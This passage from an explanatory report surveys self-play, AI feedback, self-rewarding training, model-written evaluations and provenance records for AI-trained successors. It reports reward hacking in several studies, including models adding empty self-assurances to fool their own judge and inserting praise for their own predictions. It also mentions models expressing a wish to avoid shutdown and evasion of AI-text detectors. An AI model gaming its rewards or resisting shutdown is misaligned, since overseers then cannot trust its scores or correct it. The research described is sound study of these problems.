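Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero system uses one language model both to write programming puzzles and to solve them. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs every proposed program to establish the true output, and it also checks the solutions. The system rejects programs that crash, call certain risky packages or give different results on two runs.

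A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of the model's own attempts that solve it. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, one solved in seven earns 0.125, and one solved in all eight earns zero. Puzzles that no attempt solves are an exception to the formula and also earn zero. This exception is essential. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that a system that rewards only the solver's failures drifts towards unsolvable noise, while one that rewards only successes drifts towards trivial tasks.

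This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on code and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training puzzle was about code.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without the interpreter as well. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most frequent answer as correct. If a share *a* of the answers matches it, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|a − ½|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers match. The Challenger then writes 8,000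 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these, and the next round begins.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, according to the main results table (the abstract gives a slightly smaller gain of 6.5 points). Questions from an untrained Challenger were enough to raise it to 45.0. When *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reran R-Zero on the same base model, the average rose only from 46.2 to 49.1. The final scores nearly match, so most of the difference in gains comes from the starting scores. The two projects also used different training settings. For example, the Challenger wrote 10,000 candidate questions per round in the rerun, up from 8,000 in the original.

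### Why majority votes stop working

Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested with R-Zero improved at first but eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it declined.

A majority vote can amplify a model's errors as well as its knowledge. With eleven independent voters and two possible answers, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so their votes are far from independent. R-Zero deliberately trains on questions where the Solver's answers are split, which are the questions where its majority answer is least reliable.

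Votes can still work when each task is only slightly harder than the last. In *Recursive Improvement*, Kellogg describes a model that trained itself to multiply longer and longer numbers. Small errors built up until performance collapsed, but the model kept improving when majority voting was used to filter its training data. Kellogg notes that the method requires problems with clear answers and a skill the model has from the start.

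The choice of tasks may matter even more than the reward for solving them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tests the reward separately from the gate, the rule that decides which self-written tasks enter training. Training stayed stable under every reward tested when the gate was strict, even when the reward was based only on the model's agreement with itself, but collapsed under all of them when the gate was removed. Huang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they removed R-Zero's filter on questions, which lowered its general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7.

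### What "zero data" leaves out

Many later systems reintroduce some outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. According to a comparison in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), SPICE draws its questions and reference answers from documents, while Agent0 gives the model tools but still relies on majority votes.

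*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer. A Challenger writes tasks based on documents, a Solver searches for material and then answers them, and a frozen copy of the initial model writes a rubric for each task and uses it to grade the answers. Scores on eight benchmarks rose by up to 10.4 points, and the method matched or beat training on about 9,000 curated prompts. Kwan and colleagues call it "data-free", although the documents and the instruction-tuned starting models came from elsewhere. They identify rubric quality as the bottleneck. *J-Zero* (2026) likewise adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver.

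*MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that take images as input. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after five, when it reached 56.6%. So the decline that Huang and colleagues saw doesn't always come so early. Here too, the model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions before self-play began.

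| System | Source of the tasks | What decides success | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game | The rules |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter | A pretrained model, the interpreter, three types of puzzle, one seed program |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model | The majority of the model's own answers | A pretrained model |
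| SCOPE | A copy of the model, using documents | A frozen copy of the initial model | An instruction-tuned model and the documents |

For language models, "zero data" means that people supply no tasks, answers or worked reasoning during this stage of training. It doesn't cover pretraining, which had already given the model most of what people have written about mathematics and code. The seed program in Absolute Zero hardly matters, because it only returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

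The model that training starts from matters far more. Absolute Zero raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter coding model by 5.7 points and that of a 14-billion-parameter one by 13.2. Llama 3.1 8B, which started with much lower scores, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, less than the 20.5 it reached with a comparison method that used curated problems. AlphaZero is the only system in the table that could be said to have started from rules alone.

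### New abilities or better use of old ones

This dependence on the base model raises the question of whether training on checked attempts creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 47.5%, which makes it much more useful. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A, so pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

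*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that, across several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when both had few attempts, but worse when both had many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

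Cai and colleagues found much the same in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Then, in each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it failed to solve in 256 attempts, had a teacher model write out the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on these traces before more reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. A little help from another AI therefore extended the range of problems the models could solve, which training on their own attempts had not done.

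This boundary may not be fixed. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model's score at large *k* may therefore include problems it got right only by chance. Cai and colleagues cite studies that examined the working as well as the answer and found that RLVR improved reasoning. They also cite one in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what models could solve. Experiments on 8-billion-parameter models also can't show what much larger training runs achieve.

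The distinction may matter less to a regulator than to a researcher. An ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is right. If training makes it appear every time, the model can do something in practice that it couldn't before, even if the ability was "already there".

But a correct reward doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming, scoring each program 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. That was a single run, but Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated runs of ten short training campaigns, with models of two sizes. The tasks never changed, so the model wasn't forgetting old tasks as it learned new ones. Lin interprets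 the result to mean that training first sharpened useful habits from pretraining, then narrowed the model around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

This run used REINFORCE, a basic algorithm. With GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model finished its ten campaigns at an average of 20.7%, up from 11.8% with REINFORCE, but it still lost about 17 points from its peak within each campaign. Other teams have had more stable results. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), for example, training with a learned reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while GRPO with scores from running the code stayed stable and kept improving. A sound verifier seems to remove one cause of collapse but not others.

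### Whether the loop is closed or open

Whether training on checked attempts is a closed loop depends on whether it is enough for the model to supply the data or whether it must also judge its own success. The model writes every token that training reinforces, and in self-play it writes the problems too, but something outside the model decides what counts as success. Most published systems depend on such a check. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 recent self-improvement systems and finds that 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In a wider count of 55 closed loops, all but two relied on exact checks, simulations or the reproduction of a reported result.

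The two readings rest on the same facts but differ over who controls what the successor learns. For case B, the second reading is more convincing for the part of the grading done by the verifier. If the developer replaced the answer key with one full of errors, the same model would learn to give wrong answers, and the log would still contain only its own attempts. R-Zero has no such external standard, so it closes the loop in both the data sense and the judgement sense, although people designed the procedure and the gains stopped within a few rounds.

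An external checker doesn't make a training loop harmless, though. A fixed standard lets people decide what counts as success, but it doesn't limit how capable the system becomes. AlphaZero surpassed every human player even though the rules of chess never changed while it trained. A checker also misses anything it doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which a check on the final answer would never penalise.

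People control the standard only as long as they write the checks. If a model writes the test suite, the model's output determines what counts as a correct program, even though a computer can still run the tests mechanically.

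## Training on model judgements: AI feedback and model-written evaluations

Developers can't write a test suite that checks whether a letter of condolence is tactful. For tasks like this, they originally paid people to compare pairs of answers, and now they often use a model instead. This closes the loop in the judgement sense, even if the judging model writes nothing that the next model trains on.

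### From principles to a reward

RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, has four steps.

1. People write principles that describe a good answer.
2. The model in training gives two answers to the same request, and a feedback model estimates how likely each is to be the one that fits a principle better.
3. The developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy, meaning the model that will become the assistant, to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

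The reward model assigns each answer a score r. The gap between two scores gives the probability that answer *a* is preferable to answer *b*:

P(a over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the feedback model's as closely as possible. If the feedback model gives *a* a 90% probability, the scores match this exactly when *a* leads by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

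In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the comparisons in step 2 and the rest is the same. Even then, a model produces the reward during training, because nobody could rate every answer the policy tries. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) make this point about their earlier work in *Constitutional AI*. A rule against using AI judgements to train a successor would therefore also cover RLHF, unless it exempted models that imitate human raters.

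### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced RLAIF to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

Training began with a supervised stage. A helpful model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful, and large models did about as well when they skipped the criticism.

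For the reinforcement learning stage, a feedback model made 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people made 135,296 for helpfulness. AI judgements were therefore about 57% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained with human labels for harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Anthropic had told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels probably rewarded evasion.

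With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction. They also found that a feedback model that reasoned step by step before choosing became almost certain of every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula above, 99% confidence corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, and 60% to a gap of only 0.4. Both fixes depended on people reading the model's answers and noticing the problem.

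### Constitutions and rubrics since 2025

Anthropic still uses a constitution, although the document and the training methods have changed a great deal. In January 2026 it replaced its list of separate principles with a long text that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic said at the time that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for future versions, both by writing conversations and model answers and by ranking possible responses. The announcement gave no figure for how much of the training data is produced this way.

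AI feedback spread partly because it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At those rates, the harmlessness comparisons for Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. Lambert says AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. He also cites later research in which the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model.

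Developers increasingly have the judge apply a rubric, a list of criteria for one request. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and gives credit for engaging language. The judge's scores on these items become the reward. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that have no single right answer but have some nearly checkable features.

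A model often writes the rubric as well. In one method that Lambert describes, a person writes general instructions for making rubrics in a field, and a model turns them into 7 to 20 weighted criteria for each request. A judge then applies these criteria, most of which the person never sees.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes other systems that differ in how much of this work they leave to people. Rubrics as Rewards bases its criteria on expert answers or other strong references. Rubicon combines human and model-written criteria and adds defences against known exploits. The developers of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, applied explicit criteria for success and tool use both when generating data and during reinforcement learning. EvoRubrics trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy, so the rubrics change during training.

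### Models that grade themselves

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes answers and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They started with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers. They also used 1,630 model-written examples of grading, selected because their scores ranked the answers as human raters had.

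A fixed Llama chat model wrote new requests. In each round, the model being trained wrote four answers to each request, graded each answer out of five three times, and averaged the scores. The best and worst answers formed a pair, and training made the model more likely to give answers like the better one. This training used direct preference optimization, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

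| | After training on the human-based examples | After one round of self-rewarding | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The second row is unusual because the model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of grading, so each round started with a somewhat better evaluator than the last. This is a step towards what Chen and colleagues call open-ended self-improvement, but Yuan and colleagues fixed the five grading criteria themselves and stopped after two rounds of self-generated data.

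The gain in the first row is harder to interpret because the average answer more than doubled in length during training, and longer answers tend to receive higher ratings. Blind human comparisons on 50 requests also favoured the later models, though the raters were the researchers themselves. Performance in mathematics did not improve, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor performance in that subject as a general weakness of the approach. It proposes having the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

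An even simpler version uses no written grades. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already assigns it. Training on this reward can make the model produce its already probable answers more consistently, but it adds no new evidence that any of those answers is wrong.

Longer training exposes this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve GSM8K problems and then asked it, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, at nearly the same rate as in a comparison run that used the true answers. When they continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and add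 empty assurances that this was the only logical conclusion, which made it more likely to answer "Yes" to its own wrong solutions.

Majority voting, which R-Zero used instead of an answer key, can fail in the same way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy on unseen problems collapsed at the same time as the reward for agreement suddenly jumped.

Retraining the judge as the policy changes can delay the problem. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a loop in which one model writes tasks, another solves them and a third judges the answers. With a fixed judge, the solver soon learned to exploit it. Training the judge further, even on data from the loop itself, greatly reduced the exploitation. Progress still levelled off after several rounds, which the researchers attribute to a limit on how well the judge could check answers.

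### AI selection of human-written text

Models also judge text that people have written. Developers collect far more web text than they want to use for pretraining, and much of it is spam or boilerplate. For its FineWeb-Edu dataset (2024), the AI company Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B rate several hundred thousand web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The company then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, ran it over a collection of about 15 trillion tokens, and kept roughly 1.3 trillion.

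Llama wrote none of this corpus, but its ratings determined which tenth or so of the collection would be used for training. Hugging Face still had a large influence, since it defined educational value in the prompt and set the cut-off, but nobody reviewed most of the individual decisions. If Llama had rated poetry or regional dialects too low, the filter would have removed much of both without anyone deciding that it should.

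A filter that keeps the top-rated tenth of a corpus shifts the distribution of documents by about 3.3 bits, according to the rejection sampling formula −log₂(p), where p is the fraction kept. If people wrote the original corpus, an authorship log would still contain only human-written text.

Models also help select fine-tuning data. Yuan and colleagues describe AlpaGasus, in which ChatGPT graded the examples in the Alpaca instruction dataset and discarded many of them. A model trained on the smaller set performed better. They also describe instruction backtranslation, in which a model writes requests that existing web documents could answer, then judges which pairs of request and document are good enough for its own training.

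### Tests that models write

A model-written evaluation is a test whose questions or grading criteria come from a model. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) created 154 datasets this way in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, covering topics including personality, politics, ethics and stated desires for power.

1. The researchers described the trait in a few words.
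2. One model wrote 5,000 statements that a person with the trait would agree with and 5,000 that such a person would disagree with.
3. A second model estimated whether each statement had the right label, and the researchers kept up to 500 of each kind, starting with those it was surest of.
4. They turned the statements into yes-or-no questions for the models under test.

Crowdworkers checked at least 100 examples from each dataset. For the 133 datasets made by this procedure, they found 95.5% of the labels correct and rated relevance at 4.4 out of 5 on average. They also noticed limited variety and weaker questions on complex topics. In the tests, larger models more often repeated a user's stated opinions back, and more RLHF made models more likely to express a desire to avoid being shut down. Perez and colleagues caution that such statements don't show that a model has the desire.

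The second model was a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF. It had helped train the model that wrote the statements, and similar preference models had trained the assistants under test. A blind spot in the preference model could therefore reinforce a bad behaviour during training and also filter out the questions that would have exposed it. The crowdworkers could not have caught this by checking labels, because they saw only the questions the preference model had kept.

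More recent tools generate whole interactions instead of single questions. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, researchers briefly describe the situations to explore. One model then plays the user and the surrounding software in a long exchange with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript. Models also commonly grade tests that people wrote, as GPT-4 did for the first row of the self-rewarding table.

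### How a test steers a successor

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that performs best on their tests. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's answers with the previous one's on 253 examples, to help decide when to stop training. Claude 2's judgements were not used as training data, but they influenced which checkpoint was kept, and that checkpoint wrote and graded the examples for the next round.

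Picking one of eight checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which isn't enough to specify a letter of the alphabet. Yet the choice determines which set of weights, often billions of numbers, the developer will release or train further.

Suppose one of the eight checkpoints has learned to flatter users. A random choice would select that checkpoint one time in eight, while a judge that favours flattery would select it every time. Suppose the next two models are also each chosen from eight checkpoints, one of which is even more flattering. Random choices would select the most flattering checkpoint all three times with a probability of 1 in 512. The judge would always do so, and its three choices would convey only 9 bits in total.

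Unlike reinforcement learning, selecting among checkpoints can't create a trait that none of them has. But developers also use test results to change the data mixture, adjust the rewards or abandon a training method. Each decision gives the test another way to influence the successor, and some lead training to produce traits that none of the original checkpoints had.

A developer could therefore train eight models only on human-written text, let an AI judge choose between them, and truthfully record that the training data contained no AI outputs. The loop would still be at least partly closed, because an AI's judgement determined which model was kept. A rule that counted only AI-written text would miss that influence unless the developer also had to log which models scored and selected the checkpoints.

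### Whether people still set the standard

One reply is that an AI judge only applies a human standard, because people write the principles, audit the judges and decide what to measure. Much of the documented practice fits this description. Anthropic's researchers wrote the 16 principles of Constitutional AI, and Perez and colleagues chose which behaviours to test.

Short principles leave a lot open, however. The feedback model applied the 16 principles in 182,831 verdicts, and each time it had to interpret words like "wise" or "polite" for a particular conversation. It learned what those words mean largely from human writing, so the standard still comes from humans, but no person approved most of the verdicts.

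The principles are no longer purely human work either. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, and Anthropic says it asked earlier versions of Claude for input. The two lead authors are people, and the company describes the text as a statement of its own intentions, so the models' role may have been little more than consultation. Even so, earlier models helped write a standard that later models will apply to their successors.

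Small choices by people can still greatly affect how well a model judges answers. Yuan and colleagues tried two grading prompts on the same model, both with a five-point scale. One asked the judge to add a point for each quality that an answer showed, and its verdicts agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The other asked it to place the answer in one of five categories, and agreement was 26.6%. This supports the view that people control the judge, but only if they check its verdicts against human ratings, because someone who used the second prompt without checking would have trained the model on very poor judgements.

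The better judges are good but far from perfect. The final self-rewarding model agreed with the human ranking on 81.7% of pairs. It reproduced the full human ranking for only 14.3% of requests, although the average request had fewer than three answers to rank. Human raters also disagree with one another, so 100% isn't a realistic target. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. Large models that reasoned before choosing were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

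A judge's average agreement with people can also be misleading, because the kind of error matters as much as the number. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has less noise but more bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the policy can learn from consistent ones, such as the tendency of models to favour their own writing. Reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards answers that the judge overrates, which may be rare or absent in the sample that people used to audit the judge.

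The experiment by Rentschler and Roberts illustrates this. An audit of the model when its accuracy was above 90% would have found its judgements an excellent guide, but the same training setup later drove accuracy down. Adding three AI judges from different developers and averaging their verdicts with the model's own made the reward smoother, but the policy eventually found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted.

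Giving the judge a little outside information worked much better. When it had the true answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined slightly but did not collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a model that predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions. The model could raise its score by inserting praise for its own predictions, so the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based verifier that praise could not influence.

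These results support a stronger version of the reply, in which people keep control by continuing to check against something outside the judge, even if the checks cover only a small share of the training. This is easy in school mathematics, which has answer keys. For condolence letters, the nearest equivalent is a person who keeps reading and rating them as the model changes.

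## What a provenance record can and cannot distinguish

A basic provenance record logs only where the training data came from, so it has no entry for the person who keeps reading and rating those letters. An inspector can draw the record as a graph to see more easily which differences between training runs it would show.

### The record as a family tree

The graph has a point for every model and every item of data. One type of arrow runs from a model to an item it generated, and another runs from an item to a model that trained on it. If model 3 writes a solution to a programming problem and model 4 trains on it, two arrows connect them (model 3 → solution → model 4), and model 4 counts as a successor of model 3. No arrow leads from a model to text that a person wrote.

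Companies now publish enough to draw parts of this graph for frontier models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra, the company's flagship, but does not give amounts. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 named no such models. The new summary supports the objection's second premise, that ordinary development already includes AI contributions, which previously rested on evidence from open-weight developers and outside guesses.

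The word "loop" is slightly misleading, because a model can't train on the output of a model that doesn't exist yet. If every version has its own point in the graph, the arrows never lead back to where they started. Loops appear only when several versions share a name. For example, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and attributes the synthetic data to "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models", so a reader can't tell whether a newer model trained on an older one's output or a small model trained on a large one's.

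Reinforcement learning raises the same problem within a single run. Every update produces a slightly different model, which then writes the next batch of attempts. The run appears to be one model teaching itself if the developer logs it as a single model, or thousands of generations if the developer logs every update. This choice greatly changes the graph but doesn't affect how much control people had.

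### The four cases

The simplest test an inspector could apply is to flag any run in which a model generated some of the training data.

| Case | Path in the graph | Result | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Predecessor → its outputs → smaller model | Flag | People |
| B | Earlier version → its attempts → successor | Flag | People |
| C | Models the agents chose → synthetic data → successor | Flag | Agents, with a person approving the final run |
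| D | None | No flag | Agents |

Cases A and B are false alarms, and case D is a miss, although it is the clearest example of AI-run development. Case C is correctly flagged, but only because the agents put synthetic data in their recipe, as a human team probably would have. If a human team had chosen exactly the same recipe, the two graphs would be identical, and no pattern in them could distinguish the two runs. This supports the objection's third premise.

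Even case A can go undetected if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on human-written text, as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning largely did. An inspector would see the teacher's role in the provenance record only if the developer logged those probabilities as data.

Case D is arguably artificial at present, since agents free to choose their training data would have little reason to use only human text and lose the benefits of rephrased text and reinforcement learning. But a rule triggered by AI outputs would create a reason to avoid them. Some developers might accept a weaker model to escape inspection, and the rule would then reward them for removing the synthetic data while leaving the agents in charge.

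### What a flag is worth

Suppose that inspectors examine 1,000 training runs and that 50 of them, or 5%, break the rule. Suppose also that all 50 prohibited runs contain AI outputs, as do 98% of the 950 ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but the second is plausible for current frontier development. The inspectors then flag 50 prohibited runs and 931 ordinary ones, so the probability that a flagged run is prohibited is

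50 / (50 + 931) = 50 / 981 ≈ 5.1%

The flag has raised the probability from 5% to 5.1%. Its only practical use is to clear the 19 runs without AI outputs.

Even that holds only if no prohibited run resembles case D. If ten of the 50 did, 40 of the 971 flagged runs would be prohibited, or 4.1%, so a flagged run would be slightly less likely to be prohibited than before the inspection. Ten of the 29 unflagged runs would be prohibited, or 34%, so the inspectors would do better to investigate the runs with no AI text.

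The result doesn't depend much on the exact 98% figure. If every prohibited run contained AI outputs and only 80% of ordinary runs did, a flag would raise the probability that a run is prohibited to only 6.2%. A flagged run would be more likely than not to be prohibited only if the share of ordinary runs with AI outputs fell to about 5%, far below current practice.

### Counting tokens

A drafter might replace the yes-or-no flag with a limit on the AI-written share of the data. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, people wrote 5 trillion, a model produced 3 trillion by rephrasing human documents, and a model wrote 1 trillion from short seeds. The last trillion comes from recent web pages, and AI systems wrote 20% of it.

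| What counts as AI-written | AI tokens | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the model wrote from seeds | 1 trillion | 10% |
| Rephrased documents as well | 4 trillion | 40% |
| AI text from the web as well | 4.2 trillion | 42% |

A legal limit of 25% would permit this corpus under the first definition and forbid it under the other two. Each definition is defensible. People supplied the facts and arguments in the rephrased documents, but a model chose nearly every word. The web text came from AI systems too, but the developer didn't ask for it and may not know which pages contain it.

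The total also depends on whether repeated tokens are counted each time they are used. The German and English model described earlier was trained on NVIDIA's collections several times over, so counting each distinct token once would cut that part of the total to about a fifth of its size.

A developer could also lower the AI-generated share of the training data by adding human-written text. If 4 trillion of 10 trillion tokens came from an AI, adding 6 trillion human tokens would reduce the share from 40% to 25%, but the successor would still learn from all 4 trillion AI tokens. The developer would need more computing power and another 6 trillion tokens worth training on.

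The bigger problem is that some tokens affect the model far more than others. Suppose a developer pretrains on the corpus above, then post-trains on 10 billion tokens, which make up only 0.1% of the total. Those tokens teach the model how to respond to people, but if AI rather than people wrote all of them, the AI share would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point. Some AI influence adds no tokens, as when a model filters human-written pages or picks which checkpoint to keep.

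The share can also overstate influence. The 3 trillion rephrased tokens mostly repeat human content, and much of what the model learns from them was already in the originals.

Directly measuring how much AI-written material changed a successor model would require training the model twice, with and without the material, and comparing the results. NVIDIA did something like this on a small scale when it tested synthetic legal data on Nemotron 3 Nano. For a frontier model, the second run could cost as much as the first. Even with a perfect measurement, an inspector would still need to know who decided to use the material.

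### AI text that nobody labelled

The 20% figure for recent web text is close to current estimates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

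The 24% is a share of pages, and a page with one AI-edited paragraph may count the same as one written entirely by AI, so the share of tokens could be lower. The figure was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the most central ones. AI text was also more common on English pages and .com addresses than on pages in other languages or on .gov and .edu addresses. Developers who filter for quality may therefore end up with less AI text than a random sample of the web would contain, though nobody outside the companies can check how much less.

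Frontier developers train on recent web pages. OpenAI lists Common Crawl as a source for Astra and reports that its own crawler collected material until about May 2026. Earlier GPT models probably wrote some of this material, which people published and OpenAI's crawler or Common Crawl then collected. This is a loop in the data sense of closure, although nobody set it up. The model-written text also makes case D harder to carry out than it sounds, because to use only human text, agents would have to avoid most recent web pages or filter them almost perfectly.

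Text from before 2022 is the obvious alternative. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value because it is free of fallout. They note that companies with large archives of this text have an advantage over newcomers, and that date stamps are easy to change. A loop-closure rule based on AI-written text would increase this advantage, because the companies with the largest archives could most easily stay under the limit.

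### Detectors and watermarks

Where labels are missing, an inspector could run a detector over the text. Burden and colleagues consider current methods for finding and removing AI text "not very effective". The web survey suggests that this judgment is fair for individual documents but too pessimistic for estimates of the total amount of AI text.

Visokay and colleagues evaluated five detectors and used two, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram produced fewer false alarms than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites, but more on .com sites. In a multilingual test, Binoculars caught only about 15% of the non-English AI-written text, so the researchers used it only on English pages. They estimated the false alarm rate partly from old web snapshots, since almost nothing on the web in 2019 could have come from a language model.

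A simplified version of their correction shows why it works for totals. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages, wrongly flags 2% of human pages, and flags 23.1% of the web overall. The true share of AI pages is then (0.231 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 24%. This estimate is good even though the detector mislabels many individual pages. In a million pages, it would miss 24,000 of the 240,000 AI pages and wrongly flag about 15,000 human pages. Using it to fill in missing entries in a provenance record would therefore add roughly 39,000 wrong labels.

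Those errors would grow if developers had a reason to fool the detector. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* describes informal tests in which light editing or a careful prompt could keep AI text from triggering a detector across a whole document. The tests reflect one writer's experience with a few documents, but a company that needed a lower AI share could have a model rewrite its output until the detector no longer flagged it.

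Watermarks can provide stronger evidence, because the company that runs the generating model adds them on purpose. At each position, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups, and the model slightly favours one group. A reader doesn't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and find more than chance would explain.

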